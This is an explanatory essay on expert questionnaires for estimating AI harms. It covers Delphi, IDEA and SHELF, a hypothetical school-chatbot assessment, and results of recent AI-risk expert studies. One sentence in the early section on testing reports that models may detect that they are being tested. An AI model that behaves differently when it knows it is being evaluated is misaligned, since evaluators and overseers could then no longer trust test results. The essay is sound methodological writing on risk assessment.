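# Expert questionnaires for assessing AI harms: choosing the specialists, asking the questions and combining the answers

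## Why AI harms are assessed by asking specialists

Expert elicitation means gathering specialists' judgements by a documented procedure, so that other people can check and combine them. Assessors of artificial intelligence use it when they need to estimate a harm but have little or no data on it. Suppose a city plans to give its 8,000 secondary-school pupils a chatbot that answers questions about homework, health and everyday worries. Before signing the contract, the council wants to know whether the chatbot could do a teenager serious harm. Teenagers have not used this chatbot for long enough to provide data on injuries. The council still has to decide, so it sends a questionnaire to a panel, a group of specialists who all answer the same questions. The panel might consist of a child psychiatrist, a few school counsellors and an engineer who knows the model.

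In the council's question, a harm is damage to someone's health, safety, rights or livelihood. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. In human rights work, severity covers the harm's scale, its scope (how many people it reaches) and whether it is reversible. Probability is how likely the harm is within a stated time and under stated conditions, such as within one school year with the age filter switched on. Risk covers both severity and probability. Engineers often break it into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history of reactor risk assessment, traces these questions to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan.

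The probability of a harm is a factual judgement, while its severity is partly a value judgement. Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin (2005), in *Formal Expert Judgement*, separate factual judgements, which can turn out right or wrong, from value judgements, which express preferences. How many pupils would need hospital care is a factual question, but whether a week in hospital is worse than the leak of a private confession is a question of value.

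### What the other evidence leaves open

The council could first look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as public databases of incidents involving AI systems. These records can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many teenagers held similar conversations and came to no harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes further defects. Reporting is selective, developers tend to highlight successes over failures, and an entry often shows only that something happened, without the detail of what the AI system did. The paper is about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but the same defects apply to child welfare. Attribution may be even harder there, for example when a pupil who was already unwell gets worse after a month of talking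 to a chatbot.

Testing the model is cheaper, and the council can do it before any pupil logs in. Testers might write 5,000 messages in the style of a fourteen-year-old and count the replies that encourage extreme dieting. That count is useful, but to estimate the risk from it, the council would have to know how many real pupils send such messages, how many of them act on the reply, and how often a parent or teacher notices in time. Jackson and colleagues make the general point that test scores show whether a capability exists but are a poor guide to how likely or how damaging its use would be. They add that models may detect that they are being tested.

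*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses expert estimates to connect a language model's capabilities to risk. The researchers would have preferred to calculate risk directly from capabilities, but concluded that the links between the two were too complex. Instead, experts estimated what value each quantity in the risk model would take at a given level of capability, a workaround borrowed from the nuclear power industry.

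Experiments with people come closest to answering the council's question. Researchers could give the chatbot to half the schools and compare them with the rest. But it would be unethical to expose children to replies the researchers expected to be dangerous, and rare harms require very large samples. Suppose a trial follows 3,000 pupils for a year and none of them comes to serious harm. When there are zero events among n people, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at about 3/n. The true rate could therefore still be one in 1,000, or eight children a year among the city's 8,000 pupils. The supplier may well have replaced the model by the time the trial ends, too.

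Expert judgement fills these gaps, but Jackson and colleagues warn that leaning on it too heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective opinion. They see the growing use of elicitation as partly a way of compensating for weak tests, and note that experts with no data to calibrate on struggle to say anything informed. The panel's reading should therefore include the incident reports and test results, however patchy they are. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating the method as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

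Not every unanswered question suits a panel. In *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, a review of 45 expert panels, Cooke and Goossens say a question is suitable when relevant theories and measurements exist but nobody can in practice measure the quantity itself. This rules out the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the inclinations of a god, on which there are no experts. Their example of a suitable question is the toxicity of a chemical to humans, which researchers do not measure directly but for which animal data provide evidence. The council's question arguably qualifies too, since researchers can study how teenagers use other online services and how they seek help. The case for a panel is much weaker when the question is about AI systems unlike any that exist.

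### From bomb estimates to reactor accidents

The best-known formal procedure for questioning experts came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, and their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Further rounds of questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and roughly 360. The narrower range was not necessarily more accurate, and nobody has ever tested it against a real attack.

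This was the Delphi method, in which panellists answer a questionnaire over several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, and may revise their own. Once the work was no longer secret, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Anonymity was meant to counter the problems with round-table discussion that Dalkey (1969) lists in *The Delphi Method*: the person who talks most sways the result, much of the talk serves individual or group interests instead of the problem, and people move towards the majority view.

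Dalkey also described the kind of question the method suits. He set out a scale from knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, to speculation, which has almost none. He called the broad area between them, where there is some basis for belief, opinion, and he thought it a mistake to dismiss everything short of knowledge as guesswork. For numerical questions in this middle area, he gave an argument for asking several people and using the median answer, the one with half the group on either side. If the truth lies above the median, everyone at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is. If it lies below, the same holds for everyone at or above the median. The median is therefore always at least as accurate as half the panel. As Dalkey admitted, this is a weak guarantee, since the whole panel can still be badly wrong.

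RAND's best-known early use of expert questionnaires was a set of forecasts reaching fifty years ahead. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, of whom 82 replied, and sent six panels four questionnaires each, about two months apart. One question asked when reliable weather forecasts would have an even chance of existing. The median answer was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that such figures were reliable. They argued that planners already rely on intuition about the distant future, so they may as well collect it systematically from people who know the field. Much the same argument supports asking specialists about AI harms today.

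Nuclear engineers turned to expert judgement because they wanted the probability of an accident that had never happened. In 1953 a statistics director at General Electric, which ran the reactors at Hanford, proposed splitting a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and estimating the probability of each. Within months the company found that it could not get realistic figures. One reason, in Bartel's account, was that its statisticians knew too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics. Anyone who brings together child psychiatrists and software engineers to discuss a chatbot faces a similar difficulty.

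The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, finally put the idea into practice. Its team of more than 50 people used fault trees, which are diagrams that break an accident into the component failures that could cause it. Where failure data were scarce, the team used experts' estimates. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, call it the first study to use expert judgement extensively. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) documented how it had gathered the judgements and opened the process to scientific review, which exposed large differences between experts.

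*The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC's historian Tom Wellock, describes how reviewers judged the commission's study. An outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and objected that the "soothing tones" of the executive summary hid how uncertain the probabilities were. The commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident occurred at Three Mile Island. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. One accident cannot show that the study's probabilities were right, but this one suggested that the experts' list of what could go wrong was useful, even where their numbers were shaky.

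Later nuclear studies tightened the procedure. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* explains that NUREG-1150, the commission's 1990 study of five plants, added the full uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study had lacked. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large nuclear safety project that had to do its elicitation twice. Peer reviewers strongly criticised the first attempt, which relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff. For the second, the organisers trained about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories in judging probabilities, questioned them in individual sessions and wrote everything down. Reviewers received that version much better. Simola and colleagues distinguish formal from informal expert judgement by whether it is documented, because nobody else can appraise an adviser's reasoning if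 it is not recorded.

### A class of risk, a system, a reply

People speak of "AI risk" when they mean quite different objects, and a panel that suits one may be useless for another.

The broadest assessments cover a class of risk across a whole society rather than the risks of one product. A national ministry might ask, "What is the probability that, within five years, chatbots will cause a measurable rise in self-harm among the country's teenagers?" Answering that requires epidemiologists, people who study how teenagers use technology, and people who can judge how the market and the law are likely to change. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, assessed risks at this level.

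The council's question is about one system in one setting, so its panel needs to know the chatbot, its filters, the schools and what happens when a pupil asks for help at two in the morning. A good question would be "Among 8,000 pupils using the chatbot for one school year, how many will need medical care because of its advice?" A counsellor who works in the schools may have much more to add than an expert on national trends. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding guidance on assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, also focuses on individual systems.

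At the smallest scale, specialists judge a single output. For example, a clinician might read a message in which a fourteen-year-old mentions skipping meals, together with the chatbot's reply, and be asked, "Would this reply make harm to this child more likely, and how serious could that harm be?" Interviews on chatbot replies to young people have used similar material. The clinician doesn't need to have a view on the market or know how the software works. Nobody has to forecast whether the model will produce the reply, because it is already written.

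Moving between these levels takes extra information. Suppose the clinicians agree that a certain kind of reply is dangerous, and testers find it once in every 10,000 replies. If each of the 8,000 pupils receives 250 replies a year, about 200 of the two million replies will be dangerous. The number of children harmed depends on who receives those 200 replies and what they do next, which neither the clinicians' ratings nor the test measures. The ministry could also learn little about the country from a low figure for the city's chatbot, because teenagers nationwide use many other products with fewer safeguards.

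### Polling experts and eliciting an estimate

Suppose the council instead writes to 200 psychologists and learns that 60% of them are "concerned" about the chatbot. This is a finding about psychologists, and its worth would depend on how the council chose the 200 and who failed to reply. It doesn't indicate how many pupils are likely to need hospital treatment. An elicitation aims at a statement about the chatbot, such as a 5% probability that at least one pupil needs hospital treatment within the year because of its advice, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. Goossens and Cooke reject best estimates without a range for this sort of decision, because such estimates don't indicate how far off the truth might be.

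Cooke and Goossens call the poll's aim a census, and the aim affects how much weight each expert should get. They cite an example from the US nuclear regulator's guidance on earthquake hazards, in which one member of a panel of five is an outlier. If the goal is to represent the wider expert community, that person's view might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. But rarity alone is a poor reason to discount a view when estimating what will happen, because the lone dissenter on the council's panel may be the only member who has treated suicidal teenagers.

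Another possible aim is political consensus, in which each interested group gets equal representation. Where possible, Cooke and Goossens aim for "rational consensus", in which everyone agrees on the method for combining the answers before seeing the result, so nobody can later reject the result merely because they dislike it. They require that the data be open to review, that the method encourage experts to state their true opinions, and that nobody prejudge the experts. Analysts must also test the experts on questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analysts know or will learn.

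That last condition is a problem for AI questionnaires. Cooke and Goossens say that where such questions do not exist, rational consensus cannot be achieved and the analyst should choose one of the other aims. By their standard, an AI questionnaire without any such check yields only a census of expert opinion, however carefully the rounds were run. This is a loss when the experts are estimating probabilities. It may matter less for severity, since no later observation can settle whether a week in hospital is worse than a leaked confession. On severity, the pupils and parents who would live with the consequences also have a claim to be heard that does not depend on forecasting skill.

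## How a panel is run, round by round

Once the panellists have signed up, the council has to decide what they will do, in what order, and how much they will learn about one another. In a Delphi, the panellists never meet and learn of one another's views only through what *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* calls "controlled feedback". Because the organisers choose what each panellist sees of the others' replies, they have a lot of influence over the outcome.

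### The steps of a Delphi

The organisers start by giving all panellists the same briefing pack, so that no one unknowingly answers a different question. The pack explains what the chatbot does and which filters are on, and defines each term in the questionnaire. If one counsellor counts a week of lost sleep as serious harm and another counts only hospital treatment, their numbers will differ even if they agree about the chatbot. But whoever writes the pack can also bias the answers. In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) warn that the team running a Delphi may steer the panel without meaning to, because it words the statements and decides which ones go into the next round. Their remedies include an independent methodologist and comment boxes in the early rounds, where panellists can object to the wording.

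Each panellist then answers alone and writes down the reasons. They work alone because a junior school counsellor who puts the chance of serious harm at 20% might hesitate to say so after hearing a professor of psychiatry say 2%. Even when names are withheld, Nasa and colleagues note that panellists may defer to authority if they can see one another's institutions. In a city with only one child psychiatrist, the others will probably recognise that person's comments anyway.

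The reasons matter as much as the numbers, and a small piece of mathematics in *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) helps to explain why. Say that before looking at any evidence, everyone gives a probability of 20% to the hypothesis H that the chatbot will seriously harm a pupil this year. The other 80% covers all the ways in which the year could pass safely. The psychiatrist has evidence that rules out a set of these, A, which held 40% of the probability. The engineer has evidence that rules out a set B, which held 30%. On their own, the psychiatrist arrives at 0.20/0.60, or 33%, and the engineer at 0.20/0.70, or 29%. From the other's answer, each can work out how much the other has ruled out, but not which possibilities. If A and B have nothing in common, the correct joint answer is

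$$P_{\text{joint}} = \frac{P(H)}{1 - P(A) - P(B)}$$

where P(H), P(A) and P(B) are the starting probabilities. That gives 0.20/0.30, or 67%. If B lies entirely inside A, the engineer knows nothing that the psychiatrist doesn't, and the answer stays at 33%. Two panellists who exchange only numbers can't tell which case they are in, so the result of their second round may be, in the paper's words, "almost arbitrary". Averaging their first answers gives 31%, which is too low either way. Written reasons are the obvious remedy, provided that somebody reads them. According to *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, organisers often handle free-text answers unsystematically.

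Between rounds, the organisers send the group's answers back to the panel. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes the usual contents: a mean or median, a measure of spread, perhaps a chart, the panellist's own earlier answer, and comments. Some organisers pass on every comment, while others pass on only those from people who rated an item unusually high or low. Feedback can help a panellist learn a fact they didn't know or notice that they misread the question, but a careless summary can mislead them. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, warns that feedback pooled over a whole panel hides differences between the groups within it. For example, if eight engineers rate a harm 2 out of 9 and four counsellors rate it 8, the panel's mean is 4, a rating that no panellist gave.

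The panellists then answer again, and may keep their first answer. Some will move because they can see where the majority is. Nasa and colleagues call this the bandwagon effect and say that anonymity does not remove the pressure. Others will keep their first number whatever they read. A narrower spread of answers doesn't show whether people learned something or gave in, which is a good reason to ask them to explain every change.

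Finally, the organisers have to decide when to stop. Many fix the number of rounds in advance, but Nasa and colleagues prefer to check whether answers are still shifting from one round to the next. Answers can stop shifting while panellists still disagree, and Nasa and colleagues argue that a disagreement which survives several rounds is a finding that belongs in the report. Extra rounds also lead panellists to drop out, and those who leave may be busier or more dissenting than those who stay. Suppose nine of the council's twelve panellists put the risk near 3% and three put it near 20%. If the three quit, the panel will appear to have reached agreement although nobody has changed their mind.

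### Three rounds with 272 experts

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues followed these steps on a large scale for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. They sent 826 invitations to people who were listed in a database of authors and conference attendees or nominated by a colleague, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The remaining hundred or so experts presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, for which the team could not count invitations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

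To join the panel, an expert needed either two years in a relevant job (for example at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy think tank) or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most met both conditions. Panellists then chose the risks they knew about and rated only those. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so each severity estimate came from fewer people than the headline total of 272.

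Before launch, six experts worked through a pilot version of the questionnaire while thinking aloud. The first round followed in September 2025. For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Panellists also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and judged who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

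In October the panellists received histograms of the first-round answers, along with the anonymised comments, and could revise their answers. In November they did the same with the October results. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Two details of the feedback may have affected the answers. Each new round opened with the panellist's earlier responses already filled in, which saved effort but also made it easier to keep an answer than to reconsider it. In the example of feedback that Saeri and colleagues reproduce, an AI-generated summary appears above the comments. One panellist devoted a long reply to disputing a sentence in that summary. Panellists could check the summary against the full comments, which were one click away, but it seems unlikely that everyone did.

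The comments show people changing their minds for good reasons. One panellist decided that the companies deploying AI were primarily responsible for polluting the information ecosystem, after others pointed out that deployers choose the distribution channels, the ranking and the safeguards. Another continued to insist that regulators bear little responsibility for AI-enabled fraud, much as judges bear little for the crimes they try. More rounds would probably not have settled that disagreement, because it depends on what "responsible" means. Panellists also still differed in how they read the scale. It set catastrophic financial loss at more than 100 billion dollars, which one panellist treated as 20 billion a year for five years, while others may have pictured a single disaster.

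### What the 272 experts concluded

The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these:

| Risk | Experts claiming the field | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
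| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own behaviour or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on companies and states to release unsafe systems before their rivals do. Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order of the top five means very little.

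Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, or a comparable collapse of rights or democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The study described the mitigations in a single sentence, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies. The figure for environmental harm also comes from the smallest group of raters.

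Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 probabilities to conclude that some catastrophe is nearly certain, because they never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe and the risks are probably correlated. They also describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, drops this qualification when it lists as a headline finding that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes.

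The panel rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people subject to AI decisions who may never use the system) most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. It rated companies that supply computing power and data least vulnerable, with medians mostly at 2. The most vulnerable industries were information, finance and national security. For responsibility, developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies such as regulators got medians of 4 or 5 for most risks, while affected stakeholders got only 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues regard vulnerability as largely a factual matter that better evidence could settle, but disagreement about responsibility as largely about values.

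The panel's concerns did not match its severity ratings. All 272 experts could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization and 22.1% disinformation and influence. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

The severity ratings and the vote on concerns differ partly because different people answered. Only self-declared specialists rated a risk's severity, while everyone voted on concerns, including people who knew some of the risks mainly from the news. Panellists could also consider things in the vote that the severity scale misses. A harm that affects many people slightly may worry panellists a great deal even if they give few points to "catastrophic". If the council copied its priorities from the severity list, it might barely look at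 overreliance, one of the risks most relevant to a homework chatbot.

### IDEA: discussion without forced agreement

The IDEA protocol keeps the private answers of a Delphi but lets panellists talk between rounds. They first investigate the question and give individual estimates with reasons. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator and privately estimate again, and the organisers use a formula to combine the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, and panellists don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to rank emerging issues and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure, although participants discussed the issues openly.

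Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on the narrow question of what a model's score on a hacking test implies about real cybercrime. The test, Cybench, has 40 security puzzles, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware with the help of an AI model if this were the hardest puzzle the model could solve. The experts started from a figure of 25% for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

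The whole workshop took two hours online. Each puzzle got fifteen minutes: seven and a half to read the material and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, nine took part and two of those left after the first hour. The researchers also discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five for the three hardest puzzles. They had split the experts into two groups, because larger groups tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. Averaging the individual estimates in the paper's appendix gives the following:

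| Fastest human solution | Group A, before → after discussion | Group B, before → after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% |

The big drop in the first row comes from one expert in group B, who revised their answer from 75% to 30%. The first answer was probably due to a misreading, which the discussion is meant to catch.

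On the hardest puzzle, however, the groups ended up 34 points apart. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidier than real attacks, so solving them proves little. After the discussion, one member of group B wrote that the question was now "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" rather than whether the task was hard. The discussion may have widened the gap by giving each group its own way of seeing the problem. But group A was already giving higher estimates by the second puzzle, so the gap may simply be due to who was in each group, and five people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

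If the organisers had run only group B, they would have reported 38% with perfect agreement and never learned that other specialists, given the same material, said 70% or more. A council with enough panellists can therefore check any consensus with little extra effort by running two separate groups.

Murray and colleagues pooled both groups and report that the models of the time raised the criminals' chances from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise them to between 40% and 65%. The models of the time were from the generation of OpenAI's o1, so the lower range is out of date. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their answer with every puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked what defences the victim had, how long the attackers could take, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had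 managed it once. The researchers concluded that the scenario needed much more detail. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which shares some authors with this pilot and also uses IDEA, each expert accordingly studies the full risk model before giving a first estimate.

### SHELF: one distribution for the whole group

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group is asked to resolve disagreements like the one IDEA left between the two groups. The experts first write down private judgements about a quantity, such as the number of pupils who will need medical care because of the chatbot's advice. They typically give the lowest and highest plausible values, a median, and the quartiles that mark off the middle half of their probability. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers and leads a discussion, after which the group settles on a single probability distribution,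 a curve that shows how likely each value is. Experts rarely agree completely, so the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls this behavioural aggregation, as opposed to mathematical aggregation, in which a formula combines separate answers. The advantage of behavioural aggregation is that the experts weigh the arguments themselves. An engineer can defer to a psychiatrist who knows far more about how teenagers seek help, whereas a simple average would count both views equally.

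This approach exposes experts to the pressures that Delphi tries to avoid. Nasa and colleagues single out in-person meetings as especially prone to conformity, and a group that must produce one curve has an extra reason to stop arguing. It is hard to guess what curve Murray's two groups would have drawn together, but a single peak midway between 38% and 72% would have represented neither group's view.

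Experts on a small panel can agree more easily, but their agreement is less informative. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a panel of three consultants who answered questions about five quantities for a clinical trial in motor neurone disease. All three had helped develop or study the method being tested, and two had helped write the trial's funding application. Such people know the subject very well, but they also have similar reasons to be optimistic.

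### Whether feedback and discussion improve accuracy

We can tell whether a second round brings people closer to the truth only when the answers to the questions later become known. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues as evidence that discussion without forced consensus makes answers more accurate. Hanea helped develop IDEA and co-wrote the study described next, so much of this evidence comes from the protocol's developers.

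In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people about 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on a particular reef. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups. Each group saw its members' anonymous answers and then discussed them by email for ten days, through a facilitator. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round. The researchers later compared the answers to all but one question with what happened.

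Participants were reluctant to revise their answers, and the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. The revisions improved accuracy, but not reliably. Of the 44 people who changed at least one estimate, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. For the typical participant, about two thirds of the changes went in the right direction.

The effect was weaker for the groups' averages. When a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time (a median of 52%), although the groups still became slightly more accurate overall. The median individual scored 0.042 in the first round on the researchers' error score, where zero is perfect. Averaging each group's answers before any discussion reduced the error to 0.032, and discussion and revision reduced it further to 0.027. Most of the gain came from averaging several people's answers,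 so a council that can run only one round would still get that part.

The study had no control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking twice. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that participants found the charts useful for spotting misreadings. The largest corrections seem to have fixed such misreadings. For example, one participant answered 60 to the starfish question, realised during the discussion that they had confused it with the percentage of coral cover, and changed the answer to 0.6, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

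It is also mildly reassuring that the 18 people who withdrew from the reef study had been as accurate in the first round as those who stayed, and that most left because they were too busy. Keeping their first answers in the final averages made the groups' results slightly less accurate, so the council should probably drop such answers from its final figures. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can now check whether the 58 people who left the 272-expert study saw AI risk differently from those who stayed. It will not be clear before 2030 whether those 58 were any less accurate.

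## Writing the questions and the severity scale

Discussion can reveal that someone has misread a question, as it did in the reef study, but preventing such errors by writing clearer questions takes less effort. The council's first draft might ask, "How likely is the chatbot to cause pupils serious harm?" Nobody could compare the panellists' answers to this question.

### What a question has to fix

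A usable question specifies the system or class of risk, the people who might be harmed, the time span, the safeguards in place and the meaning of each point on the answer scale. The council's draft names the system but not the version, and it doesn't specify the rest.

Suppose two counsellors both believe that one pupil in 2,000 will come to serious harm this year. The first considers a single pupil and answers 0.05%. The second considers all 8,000 pupils, works out the chance of at least one case as 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^8,000, and answers 98%. The organisers would report a large disagreement even though the counsellors hold the same view of the risk.

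Leaving out the time span has a similar effect, because a yearly risk of 2% grows to almost 10% over five years. The span also affects what panellists think about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study with 272 experts, the researchers chose five years because they feared that a three-year span would tie answers too closely to current AI, while ten or fifteen years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful.

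If the question omits the safeguards, the engineer may assume that the age filter works as designed, while a counsellor who has seen pupils get round earlier filters may assume that it doesn't. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their "pragmatic mitigations" vague because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would pull answers towards it even though experts couldn't say what it would mean in practice. But one panellist objected to the words "cost-effective" in the short description, arguing that AI needs the same approach as nuclear safety, where nobody economises on security.

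Panellists also need to know what to compare the harm with. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework for recording AI incidents, developed at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The framework counts something as an AI harm only if a person, place or thing was harmed, or could reasonably have been, and the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. "Directly linked" means that the harm would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi does not count as an AI harm, because it happened when staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check.

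Without such a rule, panellists have to invent their own. One of the 272 asked whether "harm" meant an absolute amount or the difference from a world without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get either, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the formula more or less harmful. The council should therefore ask about pupils who will need care but would not have needed it without the chatbot's advice.

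### Four ways to answer

Suppose the engineer thinks about six of the 8,000 pupils will need medical care this year because of the chatbot's advice, though the number could be anywhere between two and 20. The answer format determines how much of this the organisers learn.

With a verbal rating, she might tick "moderate risk". This is quick and doesn't force her to invent a number, but it hides both her estimate and her doubts about it. Another panellist could tick the same box and mean 60 pupils. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a forecast that uses a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a numerical one, and so less useful for improving later estimates. It also mentions a compromise by Wisakanto and colleagues, coarse bands that span orders of magnitude. The engineer could then choose "1 to 9 pupils" over "10 to 99", but her answer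 would leave out her upper estimate of 20.

A single probability is more exact. The engineer might say there is a 20% chance that more than ten pupils will need care. Organisers can compare that figure with other panellists' answers and, eventually, with what happens. But they can't tell whether it is based on years of data or a hunch, or how many more than ten pupils might need care, since 11 and 200 both count as "more than ten".

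When panellists spread 100 points over several levels of severity, organisers can see how likely each panellist thinks each level is, provided that they look beyond the average. On a scale from 1 to 5, a panellist who puts all 100 points on level 3 and one who puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5 both average 3, but only the second expects a serious chance of disaster. The format can also make ignorance look like a forecast, because a panellist who has no idea may give each of the five levels 20 points and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. For comparison, the highest average in the 272-expert study was 21.5%. Its panellists weren't necessarily guessing, but the published data would let someone count how many of them spread their points evenly.

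The wording of the 100-point question was ambiguous. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, panellists had to judge how likely "each of the following levels of harm" was to occur over five years. Several levels could occur in that time, such as a hundred minor incidents and one severe one, so the probabilities could add up to more than 100%. But the panellists had to make theirs add up to 100, so they presumably judged either the worst level reached or the total harm. Asking for "the worst level reached by the end of 2030" would have made clear which one to give.

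The fourth format, the interval question, asks for a quantity in four parts:

1. What is the lowest number you consider plausible?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Panellists give the extremes first so that they consider reasons for both a low and a high number before settling on a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018), an introduction to the IDEA protocol by two of its developers, adds that the format helps to get numbers from experts who are reluctant to give them. Hemming and colleagues used the same format in their reef study.

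The confidence question is there because people mean different things by "lowest" and "highest". Analysts can use the answers to convert everyone's range to a common level of confidence:

$$L' = B - (B - L)\,\frac{S}{C} \qquad\qquad U' = B + (U - B)\,\frac{S}{C}$$

Here L, U and B are the lowest, highest and best estimates, C is the panellist's stated confidence, and S is the common level. Suppose the engineer gives 2, 20 and 6, with 60% confidence. At a common level of 90%, her range becomes 0 to 27. If the psychiatrist gives the same estimates with 90% confidence, his range stays at 2 to 20. Without the fourth part, the stated confidence, the two answers would look identical. The conversion is fairly crude. If the engineer's lowest estimate had been 1, her new lower limit would be minus 1.5 pupils, which the analyst would have to raise to zero.

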